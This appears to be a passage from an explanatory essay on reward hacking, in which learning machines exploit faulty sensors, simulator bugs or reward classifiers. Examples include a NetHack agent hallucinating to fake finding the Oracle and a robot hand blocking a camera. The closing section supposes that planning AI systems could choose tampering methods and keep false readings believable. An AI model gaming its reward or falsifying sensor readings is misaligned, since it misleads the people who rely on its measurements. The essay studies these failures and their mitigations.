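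The stations near the Paris thermometer provided such readings. But the guarantee depends on q staying small. It fails if a culprit can change several readings together, as in the attacks on power grids. A learner might be able to do this if it can create faults as well as find them by chance.

The theorem guarantees that the learner will eventually discover the true rewards. It may need up to 4 · D · A^(2D) · S³ steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the average number of steps to travel between the two most distant states. With 100 states, four actions and D = 5, the limit is about 21 trillion steps. A practical learner would probably be much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

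A learner that has no independent readings can at least avoid always seeking the highest reading. Everitt and colleagues studied quantilisation, in which the learner picks at random from many states that look good. If five of 100 such states have faulty readings, it ends up in one of them 5 per cent of the time. A learner that always sought the highest reading might spend all its time in a faulty state. The method helps only if the states that really are good greatly outnumber the faulty ones.

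### A faulty motion sensor in simulation

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built sensor faults into simulated robots. A hard impact can saturate a legged robot's inertial sensors, and they modelled this by giving a four-legged walker a bonus when it hit the ground hard while moving forward. Another robot received a bonus when its front end was low and its speed high, which represented the failure of an optical motion sensor.

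Ordinary learning algorithms pursued the bonuses at the expense of the intended task. The walker that sought out hard impacts had trouble learning to walk steadily. The researchers had written both faults into the reward themselves, so the test shows how a learner responds to such a fault, but not whether a real robot's sensors would produce one that increased its reward.

Their remedy checks each surprising experience before the robot learns from it. The program trains two temporary copies of the robot's software, one with the new experience and one without. It then estimates how well each would perform, using the robot's existing idea of what is valuable:

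accept if Ĵ(with) ≥ Ĵ(without)

If the estimate Ĵ is always within ε of the true performance, the program rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. For example, if true performance is 100 without the experience and 70 with it, and ε is 10, the estimate is at least 90 without the experience and at most 80 with it, so the program rejects the experience.

In seven simulated tasks with ten runs each, the method performed about as well as a learner that received the true reward. On the three tasks with simulated robot bodies, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. A simpler method, which finalized its estimate of the reward before the robot encountered any faults, did equally well on five of the seven tasks but failed badly where that estimate was wrong.

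Both methods need some initial experience without false rewards. Random movement was enough for the simulated robots because it rarely set off the faults. The method also fails if the robot already values the wrong thing. In another task, where a bucket made every tomato in a garden look watered, the check worked only when the program predicted the results with a model of the garden that the bucket did not affect. The robot in the shower also needed information that the fault could not affect.

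### Do the tricks survive outside a simulator?

Some of these tricks depend on errors in a computer program. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek that Dharna and colleagues describe, one team learned to push ramps through the walls, and the other learned to ride on top of boxes because the program let them apply a force to themselves without touching the ground. Another agent, trained inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom, found movements that stopped monsters from firing or put out their fireballs, which does not happen in the real game. The hide-and-seek tricks would not work in hardware, because real walls do not let ramps through and a real robot cannot push itself along without touching anything.

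This is a good argument about how objects move, but a success signal also depends on a sensor and a rule for interpreting its readings, and people design both. The radio circuits did not break any law of physics, and a robot that blocked a camera would not either.

| Case | Setting | What the learner used | Would it exist in hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | Real circuit | Nearby radio signals that counted as the circuit's own | It did |
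| Hand in front of the object | Simulated robot, human judges | A single camera cannot measure depth | Yes |
| False success in a reward classifier | Robots that learn from images | Errors on unfamiliar pictures | Yes |
| Ramps pushed through walls | Simulated hide-and-seek | Errors in the simulated contact between objects | No |
| Items that nobody crafted | Minecraft | A flawed check of the inventory | Only if the software has a similar flaw |
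| Bonus for hard impacts | Simulated walker | A fault that researchers wrote into the reward | Depends on the sensor and on how the reward uses it |

Simulations can also miss tricks that would work on hardware. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation includes only the influences its designers thought relevant, whereas a real circuit can respond to anything around it. Few designers would have thought to simulate radio waves from computers elsewhere in the room. When Bird and Layzell simulated one of the evolved oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the board, it did not oscillate. A reward that nobody has exploited in simulation may therefore still be exploitable on a real machine.

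### What a machine can reach

A machine can falsify only what its actions affect. The robot in Singh and colleagues' experiments chose where to move its gripper, so it could move objects, cast shadows and block the camera's view, but it could not change the classifier's code or rewrite a log. A robot on wheels could reach more, and a program with network access might reach the log without touching a sensor.

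Designers can misjudge what a learning machine is able to affect. Layzell's algorithm controlled switches intended to connect transistors, but the switches could also connect an aerial. Mounting a camera where a robot arm cannot touch it prevents some kinds of interference, but the arm can still block the view. A second camera at right angles to the first would make it much harder for the simulated hand to appear to grasp an object it wasn't touching, because the second picture would show the gap between them.

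### How many attempts a machine gets

A robot that learns by trial and error must come across a false success before it can repeat it, and real robots are slow, so they have fewer chances to find one. Singh and colleagues' robot took only tens of thousands of steps, whereas they report that Christiano and colleagues' method needed tens of millions in simulation. If random behaviour produces a false success at one step in 100,000 on average, a robot that takes 20,000 steps has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one, while a simulated robot that takes 20 million is practically certain to.

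Speed also helps explain why electronics produced such an early case in hardware. Each circuit took about 8 milliseconds to set up, settle and measure, so the algorithm could test up to 450,000 circuits an hour, not counting the computer's calculation time. A robot arm that needs ten seconds for each attempt could make 360 attempts an hour.

Slow learning offers only partial protection. A reward classifier's score can rise gradually towards a false success as well as a real one, so the robot may not need luck to find the false one. A robot that has practised in simulation may reuse tricks it learned there, and hiding an object behind a hand would work just as well with a real camera. Robots in service can also pool their experience, so 1,000 robots taking 20,000 steps each would collect 20 million steps.

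### Machines that already know the tricks

Knowledge can replace some of this trial and error. In the clearest case that Dharna and colleagues describe, researchers used a language model's judgment of what looks like progress to guide an agent in NetHack, a text-based dungeon game. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Instead, it learned to stay on the first level and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster's appearance change constantly. When a monster beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the reward function recorded a success. It recorded successes in 40 per cent of attempts.

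Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led the agent to explore more deeply. The agent still had to find it by trial and error, because nobody had told it that mould could count as an Oracle. The tricks found with the circuits and the simulated hand also survived only because they happened to score well.

A system that can read and plan might not need to discover a trick by chance. Published reports describe the cotton in the air monitors and the devices that falsely report clean exhaust, and how investigators found them. Such a system could choose a method that suited the sensor and keep the false reading believable, which none of the learners above had any reason to do.

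Such a system might also understand what its designers wanted and not be inclined to cheat. Dharna and colleagues considered the hope that models trained on human writing would avoid these shortcuts, but concluded from their cases that the models do not. They collected those cases because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such models cheat. A planner's first attempt to cheat would probably look more like the Paris thermometer than the evolved radio. If someone did warm the thermometer, they needed very little practice, because the rules of the bet already showed which reading to change and when.
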